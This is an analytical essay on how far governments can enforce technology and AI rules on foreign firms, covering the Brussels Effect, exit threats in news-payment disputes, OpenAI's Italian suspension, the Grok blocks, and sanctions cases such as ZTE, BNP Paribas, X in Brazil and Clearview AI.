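A firm may comply with a rule in the regulator's market, it may apply the rule to its customers everywhere, or other governments may copy the rule. Of these, only compliance in the regulator's market counts as enforcement. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* adds a fourth case, in which EU law reaches foreign companies whose conduct has effects in Europe, but this only gives the EU a right to make rules for those companies, not the power to enforce them.

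The EU's common-charger directive of 2022 made USB-C the standard charging port for phones and many other devices sold in the EU. Apple complied by dropping its own connector from new iPhones worldwide. The EU had no authority over phones sold elsewhere, but to keep the old port on those, Apple would have had to design, build and stock two versions of the same phone. The case is weak evidence of how much power the EU has over Apple, because the change cost Apple little when it already used USB-C on its laptops and many of its tablets.

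We can extend the worked example in the previous section to cover this choice. Suppose a firm makes 6 a year in Europe, has no other use for the capacity, and believes the EU will exclude it if it disobeys. The rule costs it 2 a year in Europe. It can either change its product elsewhere too, which may lose it some sales, or pay to maintain a separate European version.

| Yearly cost of changing the product elsewhere | Yearly cost of a separate European version | Cheapest way to comply | What the firm does |
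|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Applies the rule worldwide |
| 5 | 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Complies in Europe only |
| 5 | 8 | 2 + 5 = 7 | Leaves Europe |

As the last row shows, non-divisibility can weaken a regulator's power as well as extend it. A firm that cannot split its product by market has to count its losses in every market as part of the cost of obeying one regulator. If those losses are small, the firm applies the rule everywhere, but if they are large, it is more likely to leave the regulator's market than a competitor that could make a separate European version would be.

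Firms have often chosen the middle row, changing their products only in the regulator's market. Zach Meyers gives several examples in the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025). After losing EU competition cases, Microsoft produced versions of Windows without its own media player or browser, and Google changed how it listed shopping-comparison sites, but both limited the changes to Europe. Meta offered only Europeans a paid subscription as an alternative to targeted advertising. Meyers thinks firms keep a change local when users dislike it, because spreading it would lose them customers elsewhere. He also points out that the Microsoft and Google changes had very little take-up or made little difference to the businesses they were supposed to help. The EU therefore did not get much of what it wanted, even though the companies complied.

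### Import share and dependence

Critics of the Brussels Effect often point out that the EU's share of the world economy is shrinking. Meyers replies that exporters care about how much a place imports, not how much it produces. By his figures, the EU took about 30 per cent of the world's services imports, the largest share of any importer, and that share was still rising between 2022 and 2023. Meta earned 22 per cent of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24 per cent, which made Europe the second-largest source of revenue for both, after the United States.

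These figures date from before 2025. They overstate the EU's share because both companies count Britain as part of Europe, and Apple's European segment also includes India, the Middle East and Africa. The figures are only indirect evidence about AI developers, which sell a different product.

Meyers argues that digital companies are especially exposed because they cannot make up lost European sales in other markets, as a manufacturer can by shipping its goods elsewhere. This describes ordinary software in the model, where X is close to zero, so the argument is weaker for an AI company that is short of chips.

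Britain's experience after leaving the EU supports the emphasis on imports. The government created its own product safety mark, UKCA, to replace the European CE mark. Meyers reports that many firms had no interest in a second assessment for a comparatively small market. The government gave way on this matter of paperwork and went on accepting the CE mark for most products, so firms mostly didn't need to leave the British market.

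But a high import share can also mean that the importer depends on its suppliers. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) describes the same trade as a European weakness, because the EU relies far more on American digital services than the United States relies on European ones. Import share alone therefore doesn't show which side would give way first.

### Forecasts for AI

Two studies in 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, tried to predict its effects outside Europe. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) considered separately whether a company would stay in the EU and whether it would also sell its compliant product elsewhere. They expected the size of the market to keep most companies in the EU. The Commission had estimated that the Act would add 6 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing "high-risk" systems, such as those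 used in hiring or medical devices, and an earlier study for the Commission had put the figure as high as 17 per cent.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the second decision depended on how early in development a company would have to split its product in two. If a rule affects something basic, such as training data, offering a separate European version means building and maintaining two systems. If it affects only a notice on the screen, a separate version costs very little. They therefore expected some rules for medical devices and some software for managing workers to spread worldwide, but thought this less likely for credit scoring, which companies already tailor to each region. The draft had no special rules for the large general-purpose models then known as foundation models. Siegmann and Anderljung thought those models might be affected anyway, because developers would want products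 built on them to pass European checks. They also noted that legislators might add rules for the models themselves.

In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler expected the Act to have less effect outside Europe. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users and are hard to separate by region, he wrote, but some hiring software is built separately for each client. Its developer could follow the Act for European clients and skip the expensive parts, such as human oversight, for everyone else. He pointed out that code is easier to vary than a factory's production line. However, he expected websites everywhere to tell visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, because a notice costs almost nothing. For AI in manufactured goods, he predicted that foreign companies would help write the detailed European standards through international standards bodies.

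Later writers doubted either the size of the effect or its value. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, thought the Act would probably spread, but worried that its method would spread with it. The Act borrows that method from product-safety law, which suits risks that engineers can measure but is much less suited to protecting fundamental rights. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* questions whether a few giants will dominate AI as they dominate the internet, and argues that AI companies may welcome regulation because it helps customers trust their products. If that is right, some companies will comply with the Act because they want regulation, and their compliance won't be evidence that regulators can compel them.

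Political changes have also made the early forecasts look optimistic. Mok observes in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that many governments now want their own models, trained on their own languages, and that the United States and China compete through subsidies and export controls. The EU finds it much harder to agree on an industrial policy than on a law. Friedlander (2026) argues in *The Limits of Great Power Economic Statecraft* that the use of regulation and trade by great powers in general to make others comply has passed its peak.

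### How the forecasts have fared

The prediction that other countries would copy the Act has been the least accurate so far. The think tank CEPA found few imitators and named Canada and Brazil as the large economies closest to the EU's approach, but Canada's bill lapsed when its parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The survey of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues also found no legal duty outside the EU to evaluate models. Siegmann and Anderljung were right that the American federal government was unlikely to follow and that EU legislators might add rules for general-purpose models. Whether developers apply those rules to their models worldwide is still in dispute.

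The best evidence that companies outside Europe are paying attention to the EU AI Act is a 2026 count by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The foundation examined 2,973 companies and found that 13 per cent had a formal framework for governing their use of AI. Of those, 53 per cent cited the Act, and 47 per cent of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. That is roughly 96 companies, or 3 per cent of the sample. Information technology firms made up nearly 40 per cent of them. These figures fit Engler's forecast of a limited effect better than the hope of a new global standard, although one in five American IT firms in the sample cited the Act.

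A company can cite the Act without complying with it, and the citation may not be voluntary. Hajdari describes the foreign companies as having no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the Act covers foreign companies whose AI systems are used in the EU. An American company that cites it may be preparing to obey the law in Europe, with no plan to change anything at home. Citing a law also takes almost no effort. Companies that cited the Act tended to have a clear AI strategy and oversight by the board. But across the whole sample, only 12.4 per cent had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article on the same data, is hopeful about the Act's influence but proposes the harder test of whether people harmed by an AI system can find out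 that it was used and challenge the result.

Public records of what developers have done are better evidence. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty was already in effect the year before the AI Office gained its power to impose fines in August 2026. A few days after the Office gained that power, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 published summaries and, on a preliminary analysis, about 20 models that lacked a required summary. The lab noted that many more providers had published summaries by the time enforcement began, which suggests that the prospect of a fine moved some companies that the legal duty alone had not. About a third of the models still had no summary, though writing one takes far less work than changing a model.

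## What firms did when told to comply or leave

Training summaries are weaker evidence than disputes in which a government made a demand that mattered to the firm and the firm withdrew something or threatened to.

### Meta, Google and payments for news

Within three years, Australia and Canada each passed a law to make Meta and Google pay news publishers. Because the same two firms faced similar demands from two rich countries, these cases are the closest on record to a natural experiment on the threat to leave a market.

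Under Australia's draft News Media Bargaining Code, the Treasurer could designate a platform, which would then have to negotiate with publishers. If they could not agree on a price, an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' final offers. In January 2021 Google told an Australian Senate committee that it would withdraw its search engine if the draft became law. Microsoft soon offered its own search engine, Bing, as a replacement, which reduced what Australia would lose if Google left. Google stayed and signed deals with several publishers.

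Facebook, as Meta was then called, carried out its threat on 17 February, when it stopped Australians from seeing or sharing any news on its site. Its managing director for the region, Easton (2021), wrote in *Changes to Sharing and Viewing News on Facebook in Australia* that news made up less than 4 per cent of what people saw in their feeds and that the company gained very little from it. Publishers, by contrast, had received 5.1 billion free referrals in a year, which he valued at A$407 million. These are the company's own figures, published during a negotiation. Easton also wrote that Google might act differently because its search engine was "inextricably intertwined with news".

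The block also cut off government pages and emergency services, as Thomson Reuters noted. Five days later Facebook announced that it would restore news, and the government published its concessions in the Australian Treasury's *Additional amendments to News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2021). Before designating a platform, the Treasurer would have to consider the deals it had already made and give it a month's notice. Mediation would come before arbitration. The government also confirmed that the Code applied to a platform only to the extent that it carried news. In the Australian Treasury's *Doorstop interview, Parliament House, Canberra* (2021), the Treasurer said that Facebook had committed in return to negotiate with publishers in good faith.

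After both sides made concessions, Australian publishers got their money. Google made 23 deals and Meta 13, with an estimated total value of more than A$200 million, according to Mumbrella's *News Bargaining Code is for ‘fair remuneration’, not for redistribution of resources*. The Australian Treasury's review, *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code*, judged that the companies were highly unlikely to have made these deals without the Code. The threat of arbitration produced the payments without any platform having to submit to it. The government designated neither company in that first year, which InnovationAus attributes to the last-minute changes.

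Canada's Online News Act became law in June 2023. Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram that August, and the block was still in place in December 2026. Google threatened to do the same but settled in November 2023, agreeing to pay C$100 million a year for an exemption from the Act. The deal expires in 2029. Google's threat probably saved it money, because the government had earlier estimated that its formula would cost Google about C$172 million a year and Meta about C$62 million.

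### Why Meta settled in one country and not the other

Differences between the two laws partly explain the outcomes. Australia's was still a bill when Facebook blocked news there, and the Treasurer had discretion over whom to designate, so the government could offer Facebook lenient treatment and still pass its law. Canada's Parliament had already passed an Act that covered any platform meeting set criteria, so Meta could avoid the duty only by striking deals or dropping news.

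The timing of a law may matter more than the country that passes it. Meta's interest in news had been falling, and in 2024 it announced that it would not renew its Australian deals, saying that "People don't come to Facebook for news and political content", as quoted in The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*. Google renewed many of its deals. Meta had also seen other governments take up the Australian idea, so by 2023 paying in Canada risked encouraging more such laws. If Australia had passed its Code two years later, Meta might well have blocked news there permanently.

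The comparison between Google and Meta inside Canada is cleaner, because the law, the government and the year were the same. Both companies earned a lot from Canadian advertising. Google could not remove news without making its search results worse, whereas Meta could remove it and keep nearly everything else. More than two years into the block, 60 per cent of Canadians still used Facebook and nearly 40 per cent used Instagram, according to an article in Policy Options (2026) that argues for the Act's repeal. A simple reading of the strong version of the claim would have led Canada to expect payment from both companies, since both needed the Canadian market, but only Google needed the activity that the Act regulated.

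The block hurt publishers, but it is hard to say how much. Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026) counts 142 local outlets that closed over five years, a period that began well before the block. The government gradually softened its position. In January 2026 it had "no intention" of changing the Act (Osman and Patriquin, 2026, *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections*). By August it was reportedly close to exempting Meta as part of a trade agreement with the United States, but the trade talks collapsed. Under that proposal, Meta would have restored news, pursued commercial deals with publishers and paid for two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money, according to CityNews' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026).

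That account comes from one unnamed official, and the minister has refused to discuss it. howardalaw (2026), a critic of Meta, points out in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* that the company would pay publishers nothing under the Act and would choose which of them to license for its AI products. Meta's head of Canadian policy said in November that the matter would "very likely" be settled in trade talks. In *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, Heer (2026) reads this remark as a pressure tactic. Geist (2026) argues in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* that the government has largely given up on making platforms pay and has replaced that policy with about C$1.5 billion of public money for culture and news in the 2026 budget.

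In 2021 Australia conceded that the Code would apply only to platforms carrying news, so Meta could lawfully avoid it by dropping news. In August 2026 Parliament removed that option by passing the News Bargaining Incentive, a levy on the Australian advertising revenue of large search and social media companies, whether or not they carry news. A company can cancel the levy by making deals with at least eight news businesses. *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) gives the rate as 2.5 per cent, while IBFD's *Australia passes law to levy tech giants* gives it as 2.75 per cent.

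At the lower rate, a platform with A$1 billion in advertising revenue owes A$25 million. Each dollar it pays a large publisher takes A$1.50 off that charge, and each dollar it pays a smaller one takes off A$2. It can therefore clear the charge with deals worth between A$12.5 million and about A$16.7 million, which is less than it would owe without them. To avoid both the charge and the deals, Facebook would have to give up most of its Australian advertising, whereas before this law it could avoid paying by removing news.

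The companies still won a concession, since the April draft had applied the levy to all their Australian revenue. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax* that Meta had also argued that the levy breached Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, and had pointed to American trade action against similar taxes. The levy took effect on 27 August, according to the Australian Taxation Office, so it is too early to judge whether it will make Meta pay.

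### Google's withdrawal from search in China

Google opened a Chinese search site in 2006 and removed results the government wanted hidden, as Chinese law required. In January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had attacked its systems, partly to read the email of human rights activists, and that it would no longer censor its results. Two months later it began sending mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. Chinese officials objected, and Google replaced the automatic redirect with a link users had to click. The government then renewed its licence to operate a website in the country. Neither side changed its position on censorship, and Google has not offered a search engine made for the mainland since.

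Google had roughly a third of the Chinese search market but described its revenue there as immaterial. It was mainly giving up future profits in what was already the world's largest market by number of users. China could do without Google because Baidu, a Chinese company, already handled most searches. In the model's terms, the country's loss (D) was small and the threat of exclusion was entirely believable, yet Google did not comply. Complying would have damaged its reputation elsewhere and gone against the objections of its founders and staff, and an estimate of Chinese profits would not have included either of these.

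Google also kept advertising and engineering staff in China, so even this famous departure was partial. It later worked on Dragonfly, a censored search app for the country, so its managers evidently still wanted the market. The company abandoned the app after the plan leaked in 2018 and employees protested.

### OpenAI in Italy and in Brussels

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an order that OpenAI stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that the company had not told people how it used their data, had shown no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once. The authority then set conditions for restoring the service, which came back on 28 April.

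OpenAI had by then published a fuller explanation of how it used data, given Europeans a form to object to training on their data, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent. It did not have to retrain its model, and the authority gave it until the autumn to introduce a stronger age check. The Centre for European Reform paper by Meyers lists the Italian suspension as one sign that Europe is losing access to new services, but Italians went without ChatGPT for only four weeks.

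OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so little of its property was within the authority's reach. The case therefore comes close to providing the evidence missing from the dispute between Ofcom and the big platforms, because it shows how a firm responded when it had many customers in a country but hardly any assets there. OpenAI complied, which supports the market explanation, though DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told the same authority in 2025 that European law did not apply to it. OpenAI probably had more at stake than the Italian market. The same privacy law applies across the EU, and other national authorities had begun asking questions, so OpenAI could have lost the rest of Europe by refusing Italy. The changes were also cheap enough that OpenAI might have made them with much less at stake.

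On 24 May, a month after ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. Legislators kept the duties for general-purpose models in the final Act, and OpenAI still sells its products in Europe.

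Meyers cites the episode as an example of technology firms' habit of threatening to leave Europe and then backing down. The episode is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done under a rule it really could not meet, because Altman was objecting to a text that legislators could still change, and a company risks almost nothing by making a threat at that stage. It does show how fast a company may retreat when both customers and legislators hear its threat.

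### Withholding one product

A firm can also stay in a country and withhold a single product, or release it late or with features missing. Meta launched Threads, its rival to X, in the United States, Britain and many other countries in July 2023 but kept it out of the EU until December, when it launched there with an option to browse without a profile. Meyers attributes the delay to the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that limits how the largest platforms combine data from different services. He saw little harm to consumers in the delay and described Threads as struggling, although it has since grown to hundreds of millions of users.

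Apple announced in June 2024 that it would withhold three new features from the EU that year, including Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires it to let rival products work with its own, and said this could endanger users' privacy. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025, in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish. Many Europeans would have had to wait until then for a version in their own language anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the law caused. At the start of 2026 Apple was still withholding iPhone Mirroring, which lets people use their phone from a Mac.

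Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024, after the Irish data protection authority asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. It released a limited version in March 2025 and began training on those posts two months later, with a form for people who objected. Meta could not physically keep its open-weight models out of Europe, so for several models that handle both images and text, it wrote licences that denied companies and individuals based in the EU permission to use them.

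By 2026, both companies were selling their main AI products in Europe, though some features and models were missing. The EU had not repealed the rules they complained about. The companies had changed some products, waited for regulators to clarify what the law allowed, and withheld whatever they thought would cost more to adapt than it would earn.

Partial exit is cheaper than leaving because the firm gives up the profit from one product and keeps the rest. Suppose the firm in the model makes 6 a year in a country, of which 0.5 would come from a new feature, and a rule would add 2 to the cost of offering that feature. If the firm had to comply or leave, it would comply, since 2 is less than 6. If it can leave the feature out, it loses 0.5 and avoids the 2. The size of the whole market doesn't affect that choice unless the missing feature drives customers away.

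Regulators find it hard to punish a firm for delaying a product because most laws set conditions for selling products but do not require anyone to sell them. A regulator that objects must also show that the firm is retaliating, when the real reason may be unfinished engineering or a missing translation. The firm can end the delay whenever it likes, so it gives up very little by waiting to see whether the regulator will compromise. The Australian levy is one of the few measures designed to make partial exit expensive, and it does so by charging the firm for the business it keeps.

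The firm takes a commercial risk because customers may get used to a rival's product while they wait. The risk is larger in AI, where several companies offer similar assistants.

### The blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. People on X, Musk's social network, had been using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Malaysia's regulator said it had already sent notices to the companies, and said they had replied mainly by pointing to their system for reporting abuse.

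On 14 January X announced that Grok's account on the platform would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user. It also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January. After X promised further measures in writing, Indonesia restored access on 1 February but reserved the right to block Grok again.

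Indonesia and Malaysia can't have provided much of xAI's revenue, yet both got a change in the product within three weeks. They could block Grok without much difficulty because their citizens had other chatbots to use. But Ofcom had also opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on the 14th, the day the change was announced. Britain could impose a large fine, and xAI has its headquarters in California. These investigations may have done more than the blocks to bring about the worldwide change, although the blocks gave xAI a separate reason to answer Indonesia and Malaysia. Blocking image edits was also a small change compared with rebuilding a model, and reporters found that the separate Grok app would still make some of the images after the announcement.

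### What the cases have in common

| Case | What obeying required | What the firm withdrew | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, China, 2010 | Censoring search results | Its mainland search site | Lasting; neither side moved on censorship |
| Facebook, Australia, 2021 | Paying publishers, with arbitration | News, for about a week | Both moved |
| Google, Canada, 2023 | Paying publishers | Nothing | Both moved; Google pays C$100 million a year |
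| Meta, Canada, 2023 | Paying publishers | News | Lasting; the government has considered an exemption |
| OpenAI, Italy, 2023 | Notices, a right to object, age checks | ChatGPT, for four weeks | OpenAI moved |
| Apple, EU, 2024 | Opening features to rival products | Selected features | Most arrived later; the law stands |
| xAI, Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Limits on sexual images | Nothing; the governments blocked Grok | xAI moved |

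No firm in the table gave up its customers, staff and property in a country all at once. The two lasting withdrawals each removed one service or one kind of content. Firms that gave way added notices and limits, or paid a price they had first negotiated down. A government therefore usually needs to know how much a company would lose by dropping only the product or activity that the rule covers, rather than whether the company will leave.

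Seven cases cannot establish how often this happens, and they are not a fair sample. Firms make public threats when they hope to change a rule, so the sample overrepresents rules that were still negotiable and firms that wanted publicity. Companies that complain about a new law but comply attract no news coverage, and their absence makes firms look more defiant than they are. The sample also makes governments look stronger than they are, because it misses ministers who drop a proposal after a private warning, which would be the exit threat at its most effective. These cases cannot show which error is larger.

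## Enforcement that does not rest on the market

In those seven disputes the government mainly threatened the firm's sales, so they are little help in judging A, the model's term for everything else a regulator can take or deny. The strong version of the claim is true only if A is always too small to matter. It is false if even one firm gave in to an expensive demand because a government controlled something other than access to its customers. The clearest test is a sanction that leaves the firm free to keep selling in the country.

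### American parts and ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone networks and smartphones, pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiring to evade American embargoes by selling US equipment to Iran, and paid $892 million. The US Commerce Department also imposed a seven-year denial order, a ban on supplying it with goods or software covered by American export rules, but suspended the order on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement.

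ZTE had told the department that it was disciplining the employees responsible. In fact it had paid them bonuses, and it corrected its false statements only after the department asked for information on 2 February 2018, according to the law firm Wiley's *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement*. On 15 April the department activated the order.

Many of ZTE's phones ran on American chips and Google's version of Android, and its network equipment contained American parts. In early May, within four weeks of the order, the company announced that its main operations had stopped. The law firm Thompson Hine (2018) recounts that on 13 May President Trump overrode the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials and announced that he was working with China's president to get ZTE back into business. The reason he gave was "Too many jobs in China lost".

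ZTE and the department signed a new settlement on 7 June. Before the department would lift the order, ZTE had to pay $1 billion and put a further $400 million into escrow, according to another law firm, Akin Gump. The $400 million was to stay in an American bank for ten years, and the United States could take it if ZTE broke the rules again. ZTE also had to dismiss everyone ranked senior vice president or above, Malay Mail (2018) reported. It had to replace its entire board and accept compliance monitors chosen by the department, according to a later note by Thompson Hine (2018). ZTE met the conditions, and the department lifted the order in July.

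This case refutes the strong version. ZTE had roughly a tenth of the American smartphone market, but the order targeted its purchases, not those sales. The order stopped ZTE from serving customers anywhere, including China, so the loss of American buyers cannot explain the shutdown. In the model's terms, A was close to the value of the whole company, and ZTE accepted a cost that no estimate of its American profits would have justified.

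The strong version could still hold if the American market for parts counts as a market the firm needs. But "needing the market" would then cover anything a company gets from a country, and the claim could hardly be false.

ZTE's record also shows the limits of a powerful sanction. The suspended order was in place throughout 2017, and ZTE's managers still lied to the department. They may have doubted, with some reason, that the United States would use it. When the order took effect, it also caused problems for mobile networks and phone owners around the world, and American suppliers lost a large customer. The president reversed it within three months. Ayres and Braithwaite's problem of a licence that is too valuable to revoke also applies to cutting off supplies.

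The Commerce Department has since used its export-control powers on AI models themselves, in the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

### Dollar payments and BNP Paribas

A bank can depend on a foreign government in much the same way as a manufacturer can. Suppose a company in Sudan pays a company in Switzerland in dollars. Neither company is American, but their banks usually hold dollars in accounts at banks in the United States, and the payment moves between those accounts in a process called dollar clearing. An international bank that loses access to dollar clearing can no longer offer customers the currency they use to buy oil and most other commodities.

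In June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty in the United States to moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, which were all under American sanctions at the time. Its staff had removed the clients' names from payment messages so that banks in New York would not stop the payments. Much of this business was legal in France. French ministers protested, and President Hollande wrote to President Obama about the size of the penalty.

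BNP nevertheless agreed to pay almost $9 billion, more than its profit for 2013. New York's financial regulator also required senior staff to leave and suspended dollar clearing for a year for some of the bank's business, mainly oil and gas trade finance. The suspension began in January 2015, which gave the bank six months to find other banks to clear those payments.

BNP's case is less clear-cut than ZTE's because the bank also had American customers and assets to lose. It owned retail banks in California and Hawaii and had a branch in New York. The regulator could have revoked the branch's licence, which would have closed part of the American market to BNP and ended its direct access to clearing. Still, the clearing suspension mostly affected work that BNP did in Europe for clients outside the United States, so a bank with no American customers would also have been vulnerable to it.

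### Control of a network

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) build a general theory from cases of this kind. They begin with the sanctions on Iran that the United States restored in 2018. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States.

Farrell and Newman describe the world economy as a set of networks, each made of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. Some nodes have far more ties than others. A new bank joins the payment system that most other banks already use, which makes that system more useful to the next bank, until nearly everyone depends on a few hubs. Companies build hubs because they are efficient, usually with no political purpose. But every hub is on some government's territory. That government can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman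 call the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could observe every inmate. It can also limit who uses the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. European banks and some American ones created it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a competing system owned by the bank now called Citibank. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between London and New York. SWIFT served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records, a copy of which the company kept in Virginia. In 2012 the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list.

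A government that closes its market stops a foreign firm from dealing with customers in that country, but closing a hub such as SWIFT makes it hard for the firm to deal with third parties. An Iranian bank expelled from SWIFT had trouble paying a bank in Turkey or India, and the size of the market in Belgium, where SWIFT is based, was irrelevant. Farrell and Newman also distinguish hubs from the two-sided dependence studied by Hirschman and by Keohane and Nye. A country that buys its oil from one neighbour can look for another seller, but a second payment network is no use to a bank until most other banks have joined it.

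The theory's second condition is that the government must have laws and institutions that allow it to use the hub. The United States could obtain data from its internet companies, whose services the rest of the world used, but Farrell and Newman found no American institution with the power to make those companies cut other countries off. They therefore expected the internet to give the United States the panopticon effect but not the chokepoint effect.

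Keohane and Nye expected such inequalities to shrink as new hubs filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that networks reinforce themselves, at least in the short to medium term. Both views have some historical support. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. Russia and China have built their own payment-messaging systems, though far fewer banks use them than SWIFT. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the advantage as one over others "in a contained system", so it does not extend to a target that finds a way out of that system.

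Farrell and Newman use two histories to test whether the idea is plausible, but these don't show how often it works. They also exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. Few regulators control a hub, so most must rely on whatever a company keeps on their territory.

### Employees and managers

Allies of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny made an app that told Russians how to vote against the ruling party. Google and Apple withstood weeks of demands and fines, but removed the app from their Russian app stores in September 2021 after the authorities threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia. The country provided a tiny share of their revenue, so the threat to their staff explains their decision better than the loss of sales does, although they did have a business there to protect.

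A state can arrest a manager who lives abroad if he visits. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the chief executive of the messaging service Telegram, when his plane landed near Paris in August 2024. Prosecutors accused him of complicity in crimes committed on the service and of refusing to give investigators information. The next month Telegram, which is based in Dubai, changed its terms to let it give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of people suspected of any crime that broke its rules. The earlier terms had mentioned only terrorism. Durov said Telegram had been disclosing such data in many countries since 2018. But by the end of the year it was answering far more requests from the United States than before, although the arrest was in France.

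Britain's Online Safety Act makes some failures criminal, such as refusing to give Ofcom information. The law firm Katten warns that people responsible for foreign platforms may therefore risk arrest if they travel to the UK. Managers can avoid that risk by staying out of the country, and a company can avoid exposing local staff by employing no one there.

### X, Starlink and Brazil

X did this in Brazil. In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, ordered it to block accounts that he considered a threat to democracy. X refused and called the orders censorship. When Moraes threatened to arrest its legal representative, X closed its Brazilian office on 17 August but left the service running. The court then had no X staff to arrest in Brazil and little of the company's money to seize there.

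Brazilian law requires such a company to have a local representative. X did not appoint one, and on 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block the service. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company, to secure X's unpaid fines. Starlink belongs to SpaceX, which Elon Musk controlled along with X, and Moraes treated the companies as one economic group.

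Starlink, which had about 250,000 customers in Brazil, at first told the telecoms regulator that it would not block X until the court released its money. It agreed to block X on 3 September, when it risked losing its licence. Ten days later the court announced that banks had transferred R$18.35 million (about $3.3 million) to the treasury, roughly R$11 million of it from Starlink and the rest from X. The court then unfroze the accounts.

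The court had collected X's fines largely from a company that had not broken the original orders. Starlink argued that it was separate from X and had been denied a fair hearing. Some Brazilian lawyers also objected, because SpaceX had other shareholders who owned no part of X. A panel of five justices had unanimously upheld the block on X. Few courts elsewhere would so readily let a regulator treat companies with a common owner as a single debtor.

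The dispute continued after the fines were paid because X still refused to block the accounts or name a representative. X complied with both demands in the second half of September, after three weeks without its more than 20 million Brazilian users, many of whom had moved to rivals such as Bluesky. It also paid the remaining fines, bringing the total to R$28.6 million, and the court restored the service on 8 October.

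The court collected its money from Starlink, but X probably obeyed because it wanted to return to the Brazilian market. Starlink also had Brazilian customers and a licence to lose. The case supports the view that enforcement depends on the firm needing its market more than people usually recognise, although Brazil could use its market as leverage only because local internet providers blocked X. A few weeks into the block, X switched to a different network service and was briefly available again until the providers adjusted.

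### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces the ability to search them. It didn't need a European office to collect Europeans' pictures, and its customers are mostly in the United States. Five European authorities ordered it to delete Europeans' data and imposed penalties totalling roughly €100 million. An investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and its Italian partner IrpiMedia found that Clearview had paid none of them.

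The regulators have tried the usual ways of reaching an absent firm. When the Dutch authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, it warned companies that work with Clearview that they could face heavy fines too, Fortune (2024) reported. Threatening local intermediaries achieves little if the firm has hardly any local partners. Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision unlawful and "unenforceable", according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. Biometric Update also reported that a member of the Italian authority hoped the US Federal Trade Commission would formally notify Clearview of the penalty and that an American judge might then enforce it. He regretted that no international convention provides for this.

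In Britain, Clearview and the data protection regulator are still arguing over whether the law applies at all. The regulator fined the company £7.5 million in 2022. One tribunal set the fine aside because Clearview served only foreign police, a higher one sided with the regulator, and the Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. The campaign group Privacy International argued there that working for foreign police gives a company no exemption (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview replied that its technology does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

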